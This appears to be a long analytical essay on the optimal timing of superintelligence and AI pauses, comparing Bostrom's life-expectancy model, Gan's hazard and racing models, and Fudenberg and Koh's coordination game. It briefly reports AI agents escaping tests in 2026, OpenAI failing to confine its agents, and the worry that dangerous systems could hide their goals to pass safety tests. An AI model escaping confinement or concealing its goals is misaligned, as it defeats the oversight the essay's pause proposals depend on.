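The 97 percent figure is the risk at which launching superintelligence stops raising life expectancy, and Bostrom has said he does not mean that such a risk would be acceptable. His calculation also compares launching now with never launching, so it responds to a ban. Most people who want a slowdown want superintelligence later and safer, and the loss from that delay depends on its length.

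### How long the wait should be

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400, or 0.07 percent). The risk P that launching superintelligence kills everyone starts at P₀, and safety research lowers it at a yearly rate g, to P₀e^(−gt) after t years.

Waiting slightly longer raises the chance of surviving the launch at a rate of g × P a year. In the meantime people die at the rate m₀, but the wait costs them the longer life only if the launch would have gone well, so the loss is m₀ × (1 − P). They also live through the wait itself, and a year of life is worth m₁ when measured as a share of 1,400 years. Waiting stops paying when the gains equal the loss:

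g × P + m₁ = m₀ × (1 − P)

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (g + m₀)

If research reduces the risk at an annual rate g of 0.1, it is best to stop waiting when the risk P has fallen to about 19 percent. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points, but about 2 percent of people would die who would otherwise have reached the longer life. If the risk starts at a higher level P₀, the best wait is ln(P₀/P)/g years.

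| Rate of safety progress, g | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait from 20 percent risk | Best wait from 50 percent risk | Best wait from 80 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 percent | None | None | 14.2 years |
| 0.03 | 44 percent | None | 4.1 years | 19.8 years |
| 0.1 | 19 percent | 0.3 years | 9.5 years | 14.2 years |
| 1 | 2.4 percent | 2.1 years | 3.0 years | 3.5 years |

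Bostrom uses the same formula in his appendix, but he describes progress by the fraction of the risk removed each year. Removing exactly 10 percent a year corresponds to a g of 0.105, and he finds a wait of 9.4 years at that rate.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favor an early launch. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent. If g, the rate of safety progress, is 0.01, a year of research removes only half a percentage point of risk, while more than 1 percent of people die who would have survived a launch. If g is 1, research removes almost all the risk in three years, leaving little reason to wait longer. The longest optimal wait is about 9.6 years, when g is near 0.08.

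The 97 percent figure makes these results look more favorable to racing ahead than they are. Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent and expects moderate safety progress should wait almost a decade, even if she cares only about people alive today. If she puts the risk at 10 percent, the median answer in AI Impacts' survey, she should launch at once unless g is above 0.22. If g is 1, she should wait 1.4 years, close to the extra year or two Amodei wants.

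### Deaths during the wait

Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die every year from the start. The actual figure is about 0.75 percent (62 million of roughly 8.2 billion people). The model uses the correct average remaining life but spreads the deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die several decades from now. It therefore overstates deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three.

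For a 50 percent risk and a g of 0.1, using 0.75 percent in the formula raises the best wait from 9.5 to about 21 years. The right answer is probably between the two, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. If the initial risk is 10 percent, some delay is worthwhile once g is above 0.06, rather than 0.22. The 97 percent threshold does not change, because it depends only on average lifespans.

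### Whether AI would end ageing

If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to 60 years rather than 1,400, the best wait would more than double, from 9.5 to about 20 years. But if it had a one-in-ten chance of ending ageing and otherwise gave people 60 years, the average would be 194 years and the best wait would be 11.5 years. A small chance of an enormous benefit can therefore produce most of Bostrom's result, provided that people value a chance of extra centuries in proportion to the number of years.

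New treatments also take time to reach patients. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because medicines have to go through clinical trials and then spread around the world. Even if every cure took ten years to arrive after a launch, the best length of delay would hardly change, because those ten years would follow the launch whenever it happened. A delay does less harm if preparations to deliver the treatments can happen during it. If hospitals could not deliver the treatments before 2045, launching in 2035 instead of 2030 would not make patients wait longer.

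Medicine could also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive to benefit. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The criticism is fair because his argument assumes that people have no other good way to avoid dying of old age.

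### What a very long life is worth

So far the calculation has treated 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40 years. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so most probably value later years less. Bostrom therefore repeats the calculation with a discount of 3 percent a year and a utility function in which each extra year adds a little less value than the one before. In other versions, he assumes life after superintelligence would be better as well as longer. The table gives the best length of delay when the risk starts at 50 percent.

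| Assumptions | Risk falls 1 percent a year | Risk falls 10 percent a year | Risk falls 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3 percent discount | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 3 percent discount, life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, and extra years add less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 3 percent discount, life ten times as good | None | 4.1 years | 2.8 years |

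If people discount future years, the centuries that superintelligence might add to their lives are worth much less to them, so they have less reason to risk the decades they already expect. But discounting also makes them want a better life sooner, and if that life would be good enough, this favors an earlier launch. Assumptions about the discount rate and the quality of that life hardly matter if research halves the risk every year, but if research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, they can change the best wait from nothing to 29 years.

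### Who gains and who bears the risk

The best launch date varies from person to person. With a 50 percent risk and a g of 0.1, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait less than a month, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A government that gave extra weight to the worst-off would therefore choose an earlier date than one that weighted everyone equally.

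He rejects the view that people gain little from living past about 70. Old age is often unpleasant now because of illness and loneliness, which he assumes superintelligence could cure or relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

Bostrom's averages assume that everyone gets the treatments. Several commenters doubt this, and one asks whether the gamble would still be worthwhile if only billionaires lived 1,400 years. Suppose a tenth of the population got the treatments and everyone else still had 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching would raise the average at any risk below 77 percent. But nine in ten people would risk their lives for no extra years. The person-affecting case for an early launch therefore depends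 on political decisions about who gets the treatments, as well as on the medicine itself.

### Delays that last too long

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. It might cause a recession that made people see the world as a fight over limited resources, or leave behind a powerful surveillance system that governments later abused. It would also prolong people's exposure to dangers that better AI might help them manage.

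The largest possible loss from a temporary pause would come if it never ended. Each time the launch date arrived, leaders might prefer to wait a little longer. Those who were neither old nor ill would have a personal reason to postpone the launch, and their successors might have the same reason decades later.

Bostrom's formula gives a rough idea of how much the chance of a permanent pause matters. If the initial risk is 50 percent and g is 0.1, waiting 9.5 years raises average remaining life from 700 to about 900 years. A 23 percent chance that the pause became permanent would cancel that gain. If the initial risk is 20 percent, waiting adds only a few weeks of life expectancy, so even a tiny chance of a permanent pause would outweigh the gain. This is a reason to set the conditions for ending a pause before it begins.

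### Matthew Barnett's two arguments

Matthew Barnett gives two reasons for opposing a delay. One is that delaying cures would gravely harm people alive today, including the parents of people campaigning for a delay. Bostrom makes a similar argument.

Another commenter replied that a person who dies before a cure exists has missed a benefit but has not been harmed, since nobody can sue a scientist for retiring a year before a discovery. Barnett compared a government-imposed pause to pointing a gun at a surgeon to stop an operation. Whether the deaths count as harms or missed benefits affects who should have to justify a policy, but not the number of deaths.

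Barnett's other argument is for people who care mainly about future generations. An asteroid that killed everyone might end civilisation on Earth for good, but AIs that replaced humanity could build a civilisation of their own. If their lives had moral value, much of the future's value would survive. He suspects that people who want a delay are really relying on a preference for the human species, which an impartial utilitarian should not share.

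That argument depends on whether AIs could have experiences that matter and whether they would create a good society. Barnett accepts that someone could defend a delay by arguing that AIs wouldn't create a good society, but says advocates seldom provide evidence for this. There is little evidence that they would, either. People may also reasonably care whether their own children and culture survive, even if something equally valuable would replace them.

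Barnett admits that his case depends largely on the risk being low. He thinks someone who puts it below about 15 percent has good personal reasons to want faster progress, but that a delay makes sense for someone who thinks AI will probably cause extinction. The best date also depends on what a delay achieves. According to Bostrom's formula, a person who puts the risk at 15 percent should still want to wait if g is above about 0.14.

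### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving out most of what people care about. Bostrom's model counts the length and quality of existing people's lives, but many people also want humanity to continue after they die. Häggström expects that an ordinary person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of everyone being killed she would accept in return for living to 1,000, and that she would not accept even 1 percent.

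Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Nobody could opt out of the risk the way a patient can refuse surgery. Bostrom says he is examining only one moral perspective. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers may still act on.

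Bostrom answered similar complaints from commenters on the forum version of his paper. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view, and he thinks it is useful to examine one part at a time. His earlier work examined the view that counts future generations in the same way. On consent, he says that analysing the trade-offs can inform a decision no matter who should make it.

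He also replies that people's concern for each other roughly cancels out, since someone who wants a later launch for her children's sake may want an earlier one for her parents'. This seems plausible for living relatives but not for people who haven't been born, because concern for them gives no matching reason to hurry. One commenter pointed out that if past generations had followed the model's reasoning, they would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality.

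### Counting future generations

In 2003 Bostrom argued that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. Suppose humanity could survive for a billion years. A year's delay loses a billionth of that future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in a billion. On this view the 62 million deaths a year still matter, but they are few compared with the people who might live later.

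The philosopher Toby Ord adds that future people may not lose even a year if progress is delayed by a year. If something unconnected with human progress will end humanity at a fixed date, reaching each stage a year late means losing a year of the most advanced stage. But if the delay also postpones the end by a year, for instance because people take a year longer to invent the technology that destroys them, future people lose nothing.

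Waiting would still be dangerous if something else could wipe out humanity in the meantime. Damon Binder published a timing model in 2021, which Bostrom summarises, that weighs this background risk against the risk of launching superintelligence. Waiting pays as long as safety research raises the chance of surviving the launch by a larger percentage each year than the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If λ is that yearly chance, waiting stops paying when

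P = λ / (λ + g)

This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula, with humanity's chance of extinction in place of an individual's chance of death. If λ is 0.1 percent and g is 0.1, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to 1 percent instead of 19 percent, and the best wait when the risk starts at 50 percent is 39 years instead of 9.5. So two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree by about 30 years on how long to wait, because only one of them counts future generations.

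Most people probably hold a view in between. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considered people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls 10 percent a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Existing people could still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to 6 percent. The wait grew by at least four years in every case the commenter tried.

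### Growth against risk

In the 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, summarised by Bostrom, the economist Chad Jones studies a related choice, in which AI makes people richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. He finds that how long society should run such an AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income comes to matter less to people as they get richer. He also finds that people can accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates as well.

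A simplified example shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units to each of two people. The first gains another 2.3 units every time her income grows tenfold. The second also values extra income, but a year's value to him is 7 − 1/(income relative to today), so it never exceeds 7 units. The table gives the largest risk of death each would accept for a higher income.

| What AI provides | Person with no ceiling | Person with a ceiling |
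|---|---|---|
| Ten times the income | 28 percent | 13 percent |
| A thousand times the income | 54 percent | 14 percent |
| The same income for twice as long | 50 percent | 50 percent |

Each increase in income improves a person's life by less than the last, but a longer life gives them more years to enjoy what they already have. Someone whose needs are largely met may therefore have little reason to risk extinction for economic growth, yet accept a substantial risk of it for a cure for ageing. Medicine thus matters much more than higher incomes to the premise that people lose out when AI is delayed.

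Jones argued in a 2016 paper that societies may want to restrain growth and spend more on safety as they become richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner replied in 2020 that growth could also shorten a dangerous period in which people can build weapons capable of ending civilisation but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Growth could then lower total risk even if it raised risk at first.

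### Slowing the frontier without slowing its use

Delaying more capable systems doesn't have to delay the use of existing ones. IFP's version of pacing would move chips and staff away from dangerous automated research, and some of them would go to running models for customers and building new applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

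IFP also wants near-term policies to speed up the spread of existing AI, or at least to slow it as little as possible. It worries that if governments do not prepare a careful way to pace AI development, frightened voters will demand something cruder. A ban on new data centers, for instance, would hold back medical and commercial uses along with dangerous research. Even a careful policy would make customers wait longer for better models, a loss that Gan includes in his calculations.

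Some medical AI already works without being a step towards superintelligence. Topol (2026) describes EchoPrime, which interprets ultrasound videos of the heart. Its developers trained it on more than 12 million videos paired with written reports, and it outperformed earlier systems. A commenter on *The costs of caution* argues that people can therefore be cautious about language models without holding back medicine. Another commenter replies that an AI biologist could be extremely dangerous, since a system as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language might threaten civilisation. Regulators would have to decide which medical systems are dangerous.

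Pacing of this kind would preserve most of what existing AI can offer, but it would still delay the benefits that only superintelligence could bring, which are the source of Bostrom's 1,400 years. Those benefits might become less urgent if existing AI improved medicine in the meantime. If it helped halve the death rate in his model, the best wait would rise from 9.5 to 15.6 years, assuming a starting risk of 50 percent and g at 0.1.

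## When a month of delay is worth most

People who think a delay would do more good than harm still have to decide when it should happen. The placement premise is that slowing AI now, and not only later, is worthwhile. Gan calculates that a pause helps most at the start of the takeoff period and does harm near the end. Bostrom argues nearly the reverse, that companies should often develop powerful AI quickly and pause only once they have it.

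### Two kinds of danger

Monthly hazards add up over time, and a total hazard H gives a probability of catastrophe of

1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a chance of about 11 percent. A total hazard of 1.386 gives 75 percent, the AI Futures Project's figure for full speed.

State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model whose behavior isn't yet known. Gan compares them to the dangers of climbing a mountain. Cold and thin air do more harm the longer climbers stay high up, while the risk of a fall depends on how far they climb, not how fast. During a pause, the company adds no step hazard, but state hazard keeps accumulating because its current models are still running.

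Suppose moving to the next model carries a hazard of 0.10, and a year of research would halve it. The company can move after three months, before the research has achieved anything, or wait the full year. If running its current model adds a hazard of 0.002 a month, waiting lowers the total chance of catastrophe from 10 to 7 percent, but if it adds 0.02 a month, waiting raises the chance from 15 to 25 percent. Delay can therefore increase the danger even when the research works, if the company keeps running a dangerous model in the meantime.

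### What a month is worth in Gan's scenario

Gan measures the value of a short pause by how much hazard it removes:

value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the protection added by a month of safety research, A is the hazard still ahead if development continues, and w is the hazard of standing still for a month with the current model. At the start of the takeoff period, m is 0.086, so a month of research removes about 8 percent of every later hazard. A is the full 1.386, and w is only 0.002 because the first model is fairly safe. The value of a month of delay is therefore about 0.117, and subtracting it from the total hazard lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

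Later months of delay are worth less because waiting becomes more dangerous and less future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The value of another month turns negative at month 15.9 of the 18.

The value of a month of delay also depends on what the company does with its chips during the pause. If the chips from capability research go to safety research, knowledge grows about twice as fast as usual. If every chip serves customers, knowledge still grows half as fast, because the company learns something from watching its models in use. The table applies Gan's formula to several starting dates.

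| Pause begins | Hazard still ahead | Hazard of standing still for a month | Value with the usual safety research | Value if freed chips go to safety | Value if all chips serve customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.255 | 0.057 |
| Month 6 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.245 | 0.053 |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 0.211 | 0.035 |
| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.143 | −0.006 |
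| Month 16 | 0.91 | 0.088 | −0.009 | 0.082 | −0.048 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | −0.126 | −0.060 | −0.154 |

Pausing immediately for a month and using the freed chips for safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 68 percent. If the company instead uses all the chips to serve customers, as in the simplest option on the AI Futures Project's list, the chance falls only to between 73 and 74 percent. Both estimates are for a company that then resumes exactly the path it left, without using its extra chips to catch up.

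### Where the numbers come from

Gan fitted m to the AI Futures Project's guess that requiring safety cases would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He treated the requirement as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and solved for the value of m that gives a 40 percent risk. The result, 0.117, is therefore the group's guess expressed in different units, so it gives no new reason to believe that safety cases would cut the risk that much.

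The claim that an early month of delay does some good is more robust than the estimate of how much good it does. Pausing adds so little risk at the start that a month would still reduce total risk if research were only 2 percent as productive as Gan assumes. But this depends on how he distributes the hazard over time. He puts three-quarters of the full-speed hazard in the second half of the capability gain, which takes about the last three months. He also assumes that state hazard makes up half of the total. If all of the hazard were state hazard, pausing would stop being worthwhile about a month earlier, and if none of it were, a pause would never do harm.

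A month of delay is also worth less when the total risk is lower. If developing AI at full speed carried a 25 percent risk and research reduced the hazard in the same proportion, a month of delay at the start would lower the risk to about 23 percent.

Another problem with using these figures to support slowing down today is that a month of delay now probably falls before Gan's scenario begins. His month 0 is when AI fully automates AI programming, and Anthropic counted none of its research work as fully automated in August. Current models presumably carry even less state hazard than his first one, so waiting adds less risk. But what researchers learn from current models also has to carry over to models that differ more from the ones they studied.

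### Rules that slow AI at the wrong time

A gradual slowdown can do more harm than a pause, because the company spends longer at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones. Gan compares six rules. He sets five so that no milestone arrives more than a year late, and the sixth causes no delay. The table shows by how many percentage points each rule changes the chance of catastrophe, which is 75 percent at full speed.

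| Rule | Research as productive as Gan assumes | Research a quarter as productive | Research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for safety and customers | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Pause, with freed chips in safety research | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| Pause, with all chips serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Cap on monthly hazard | −10.5 | +24.5 | Development stalls |
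| Lag on the models used for research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| More chips for safety, taken from customers | −29.1 | −7.4 | No change |

The lag does badly because it holds a company back most near the end, when its models are improving fastest, so the company spends its extra months running very capable models. The lag in this comparison is 21 months, much longer than the nine months the AI Futures Project suggested, and a shorter lag would have smaller benefits and harms.

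The cap on hazard, which the group prefers in principle, gives the worst result if research is weak. In these simulations the company runs at full speed until its hazard reaches the cap and only then slows down. It then stays just below the cap for many months, and moderate hazard over a long time can add up to more than high hazard over a short time. A company that prepared before it reached the cap would do much better.

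The last row shows the effect of the earlier suggestion that companies should first give safety research more chips. Taking those chips from customers lowers the risk by 29 points without delaying anything, which is about half the reduction the best rule achieves.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A government that promises both a ceiling on monthly hazard and a delay of at most a year can fail if safety research isn't productive enough. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.049 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no rule can keep both promises. If it is at least 69 percent as productive, he finds a plan that does. Between those figures, he doesn't know whether such a plan exists.

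Under the plan, the company puts all its chips into safety research for a year. It then follows the full-speed path a year late, as in the replay described earlier, with an eighth of its chips in capability research and the rest in safety. If research is 69 percent as productive as he assumes, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in his full-speed scenario. If research is fully as productive as he assumes, the chance is 2 percent.

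Customers get nothing until month 30. They lose all of the first two years' services but only 13 percent of the value of five years' services, because compute grows so fast that most of the value comes later. If the government could rule out any productivity below Gan's own figure, customers could lose less at the same 8 percent risk. The company would learn for seven and a half months and then keep 39 percent of its chips for customers, who would lose about 4 percent of five-year value.

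The stricter plan's main weakness is financial. A company without customers for two and a half years would have no revenue from sales to pay for the chips that Gan assumes it keeps buying, so a government or very patient investors would have to pay instead. If compute grew more slowly, repeating the old path would use a larger share of it and leave less for safety.

A hazard held at the ceiling of 0.049 a month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than full speed. The plan's risk is only 8 percent because its hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A government that cared about the total risk would do better to limit the total hazard directly.

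A monthly ceiling also restricts when a pause can happen. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed exceeds the ceiling from month 13.1. A pause that starts later may still lower the total risk, but the government will already have broken its promise.

### Bostrom's case for pausing late

Bostrom's basic model assumes that safety research lowers the risk at a constant rate. In a longer version, the rate changes once AI is ready to launch. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems without knowing which design will matter. Afterwards, they can examine the real system, test it in confinement, and use it to help with the research.

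He expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress. As the easier problems run out, he expects progress to slow to roughly its earlier rate for several years, and then to become very slow.

Suppose research on the finished system cuts the risk by two-fifths in the first three months, by two-fifths of the remainder over the next year, and by 5 percent a year after that. Under Bostrom's basic formula, the best pause lasts 15 months for any starting risk between about 13 and 88 percent. A starting risk of 50 percent would fall to 18 percent by the launch. People who disagree widely about the danger could therefore agree on the length of the pause, because it depends mainly on when research starts to reduce the risk more slowly.

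In many of his scenarios, Bostrom also finds it best to reach the finished system sooner. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system in the example is five years away, and research until then removes 5 percent of the risk a year. That research would lower the risk at launch from 18 to 14 percent. But at the death rate he assumes, about 12 percent of people would die during those five years, so launching immediately would be better if it were possible.

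At today's actual death rate, fewer than 4 percent would die, and hurrying would no longer help. It would also no longer help if we counted future generations. So the advice to hurry is much weaker than the advice to pause at the end, which holds in both cases.

### Why they disagree

Gan and Bostrom differ mainly in how they expect the productivity of safety research to change over time. Gan assumes that a month of research adds the same protection whenever it happens, and that all of this protection still works on later models. On those assumptions, a month at the start protects everything that follows. Bostrom expects research to be most productive once the finished system exists, so it makes sense to save the delay until then.

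Gan tests how much such changes would alter his answer. He considers a single 12-month pause, with the freed chips used for safety research, followed by a replay.

| Productivity of research at the end compared with the start | Knowledge that still works at the end | Best time to pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | Month 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
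| Three times higher | All | Month 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| The same | Half | Month 2.1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| Three times higher | Half | Month 9.2 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

Waiting is justified in these cases only if research is better later and early knowledge loses much of its value. Even then, the best pause starts when AI has made less than a fifth of the capability gain, well before the finished system exists. Bostrom's burst of progress could be stronger than the threefold rise in the table. A one-month pause at month 17 would break even in Gan's scenario only if research at that point were about 3.2 times as productive as he assumes.

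Alignment methods from 2023 are still useful, which suggests that early knowledge can last. But researchers may learn things from a finished superintelligence that they can't learn from any earlier system.

They also differ about how dangerous it is to wait once a system is finished. In Bostrom's model the catastrophe happens at launch, so researchers can study the system safely until then. He considers that nearly finished AI might make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make weapons, but doubling the ordinary death rate to 5 percent a year shortens his pauses only modestly. In Gan's full-speed scenario, state hazard alone reaches 0.60 a month by the end, so holding the final model for one month at that rate would carry a 45 percent chance of catastrophe.

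A late pause therefore requires a company to keep its most capable system confined while people work on it, which OpenAI failed to do with its agents in July. The company could reduce the risk by shutting the system down between experiments, but it would learn more slowly.

Gan also stops counting hazard once AI surpasses top experts, partly because such an AI might help align its successors if it were still under control. Knowledge gained in the final month before that point therefore has almost no counted hazard left to reduce. If the hazard actually continues after that point, late research is worth more than the table shows.

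### Testing before a launch

Researchers can use a pause to find out how dangerous a system is as well as to make it safer. In one of Bostrom's models, the risk of the finished system is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

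The average risk starts at 50 percent and falls to 40 percent by the first test. The estimate then drops to 24 percent if the system passes or rises to 64 percent if it fails. Such tests are good at identifying very risky systems but poor at finer distinctions, since a system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten.

When developers can test the system, the best plan is a rule for responding to results rather than a fixed launch date. They launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom points out that this is useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

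His tests also rely on more dangerous systems being more likely to fail. If dangerous systems hid their goals, as Kokotajlo fears, repeating the tests would make developers more confident without justification.

### How a badly run pause could do harm

Some of the dangers Bostrom sees in pausing come from bad timing. If a pause happens too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If calls for a pause are ignored and no disaster follows, people may stop believing later warnings. Both are reasons not to demand a pause before it can achieve anything.

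A poorly designed slowdown carries other dangers. Companies might spend their time on paperwork that does nothing about the serious risks. A national security exemption could move the most advanced work into military programs, where outsiders see less and the people in charge may be worse at alignment. Pressure for a pause could also lead companies to jointly play down the risks and sideline safety researchers.

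Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of this is, and he accepts that a failed campaign could also do good, for example by attracting money for safety research. The design problems could be worse for a late pause, since officials would have to write the rules in a hurry, though preparing the rules early would help.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead. This needs no new government powers and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might also outlast its purpose, especially if it grew out of a popular movement against AI. He says the lead is currently only a few months. That might cover the short burst of rapid safety progress he expects, but not the productive year that follows.

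### Whether a late pause would happen

Bostrom thinks people can control a late pause more easily than the date when the finished system arrives. That date depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition, but a few company leaders or officials could decide to hold back a system that already exists. They would also have clearer evidence of danger than anyone has now. Companies paused some of their training in 2026 after their agents escaped from tests.

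But those pauses mostly lasted weeks, and a late pause would come when a company has the most to lose by holding back, because the finished system would be extremely valuable and competitors might be close behind. In the case where Gan finds waiting most useful, pausing at once lowers the risk by 45 points, and waiting until month 9.2 lowers it by 3 more. If only one pause can happen, planning for the later one makes sense only if it is at least 94 percent as likely to happen as the earlier one, and few political plans are that reliable. A much stronger burst of late progress would lower that threshold.

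It may also be hard to tell when the moment has come. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be a series of improvements and releases rather than a single launch. In Gan's scenario, the full-speed hazard rises from about 0.10 a month at month 15 to 0.37 at month 17 and 1.20 at month 18. A government that took two months to agree that month 15 had arrived would turn a useful pause into a harmful one. It would have to judge the timing from capability measures that are already unreliable for the strongest models, and nobody can measure the hazard itself.

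A company or regulator could build a short delay into every advance so that it wouldn't have to identify one decisive moment. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days works this way, and would give researchers time with each system, including the last. But each wait would add state hazard, and the later ones would help only if companies could keep their strongest models contained while studying them.

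## Whether a slowdown survives competition

The competition premise is that when some developers slow down, others will not cancel the gain by doing the postponed work themselves. One company can restrain only itself. A government can bind all its own companies but no foreign ones. An agreement between countries can bind every developer that matters, but it gives each country a reason to cheat.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* to introduce a model of why coordination is difficult.

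### Why companies race

In Gan's racing model, three companies each choose a fixed share of their compute for capability research, use 5 percent for safety, and serve customers with the rest. A catastrophe at any company destroys all three. If they survive, each keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins commercial leadership, which is worth three times as much as a single company's business. A company that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning leadership, instead of one in three.

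A company accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. The first term contains N because each company counts only its own share of the losses its speed may cause. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, a prize worth half the industry's value and κ at 0.075, the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month. If one rule set the pace for all three, nobody could gain a head start and the threshold would be r alone, 0.25 percent.

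| Who sets the pace | Compute for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies racing | 95 percent | 15 months | 81 percent |
| Three companies racing | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Two companies racing | 11 percent | 28 months | 53 percent |
| One rule for three companies, at most a year's delay | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |
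| One rule for three companies, no deadline | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

If only one of the three companies cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This drop is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up while the others kept their word.

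The 18 months are an input to this model. Gan chose κ so that three racing companies would spend half their compute on research and finish in that time. The model therefore shows how strong the contest for the prize must be if companies race that fast, but it doesn't show that companies race that fast.

No value of κ makes the calibration work if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent. The second limit matters because the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey was 10 percent, although that question did not assume full speed. At a 10 percent risk, a month's delay removes so little hazard that companies would spend more than half their compute on research even without a prize, so the contest would not explain why they race. At a 25 percent risk, the calibration works, and a common rule lowers the risk to about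 4 percent.

### When stopping alone makes sense

In Gan's model, companies choose their pace once and never react to what they see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies watch each other, and each advances until it decides to stop for good. A company that has stopped still earns money from the AI it has, and the model assumes that danger comes only from advancing the frontier.

Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a company's profits by 5 percent. If the chance of disaster that month is 2 percent, the company continues whatever its rival does. If the chance is 8 percent, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. If it stopped while the rival continued, it would lose customers and make nobody safer, because in this model the danger depends only on the leading company's progress.

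If each company can see at once that the other has stopped, both would stop. Once one company stops, the other would face an 8 percent danger for a 5 percent gain if it continued, so it would stop too. The first company knows this, so it can safely stop first. This gives a formal basis to Geoffrey Irving's case for a lab stopping alone.

Whether competing companies stop racing in time depends on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. If they learn too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster is certain. Learning faster prevents that but tempts each company to wait for the other to stop first. The outcome also depends on how much the companies trust each other to respond sensibly. When each thinks its rival is probably a fanatic that will never stop, both race to disaster. With moderate trust they may stop at once or never, and with high trust they almost always stop.

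Real companies can resume training a week after they stop, so a rival has less reason than in the model to believe that a pause will last. Independent evaluators inside each company could help if they were allowed to tell competitors what they saw.

A company might also stop without expecting anyone to follow. In Gan's model, a company that almost halts gives up nearly all hope of the prize, but everyone's chance of survival rises from 25 to 43 percent. By his payoff formula, the company loses only about a fifth of its expected value. Almost halting would be the better choice if the company valued surviving without the prize about 1.8 times as highly as he assumes, which seems possible for people who care about their own lives as well as their shares. This argument applies only when the risk is high, because a company that thinks full speed is fairly safe would gain little safety by giving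 up the prize.

### The pauses and the Accord of 2026

No law required the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The longest known delay was at Anthropic, which decided in November to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News.

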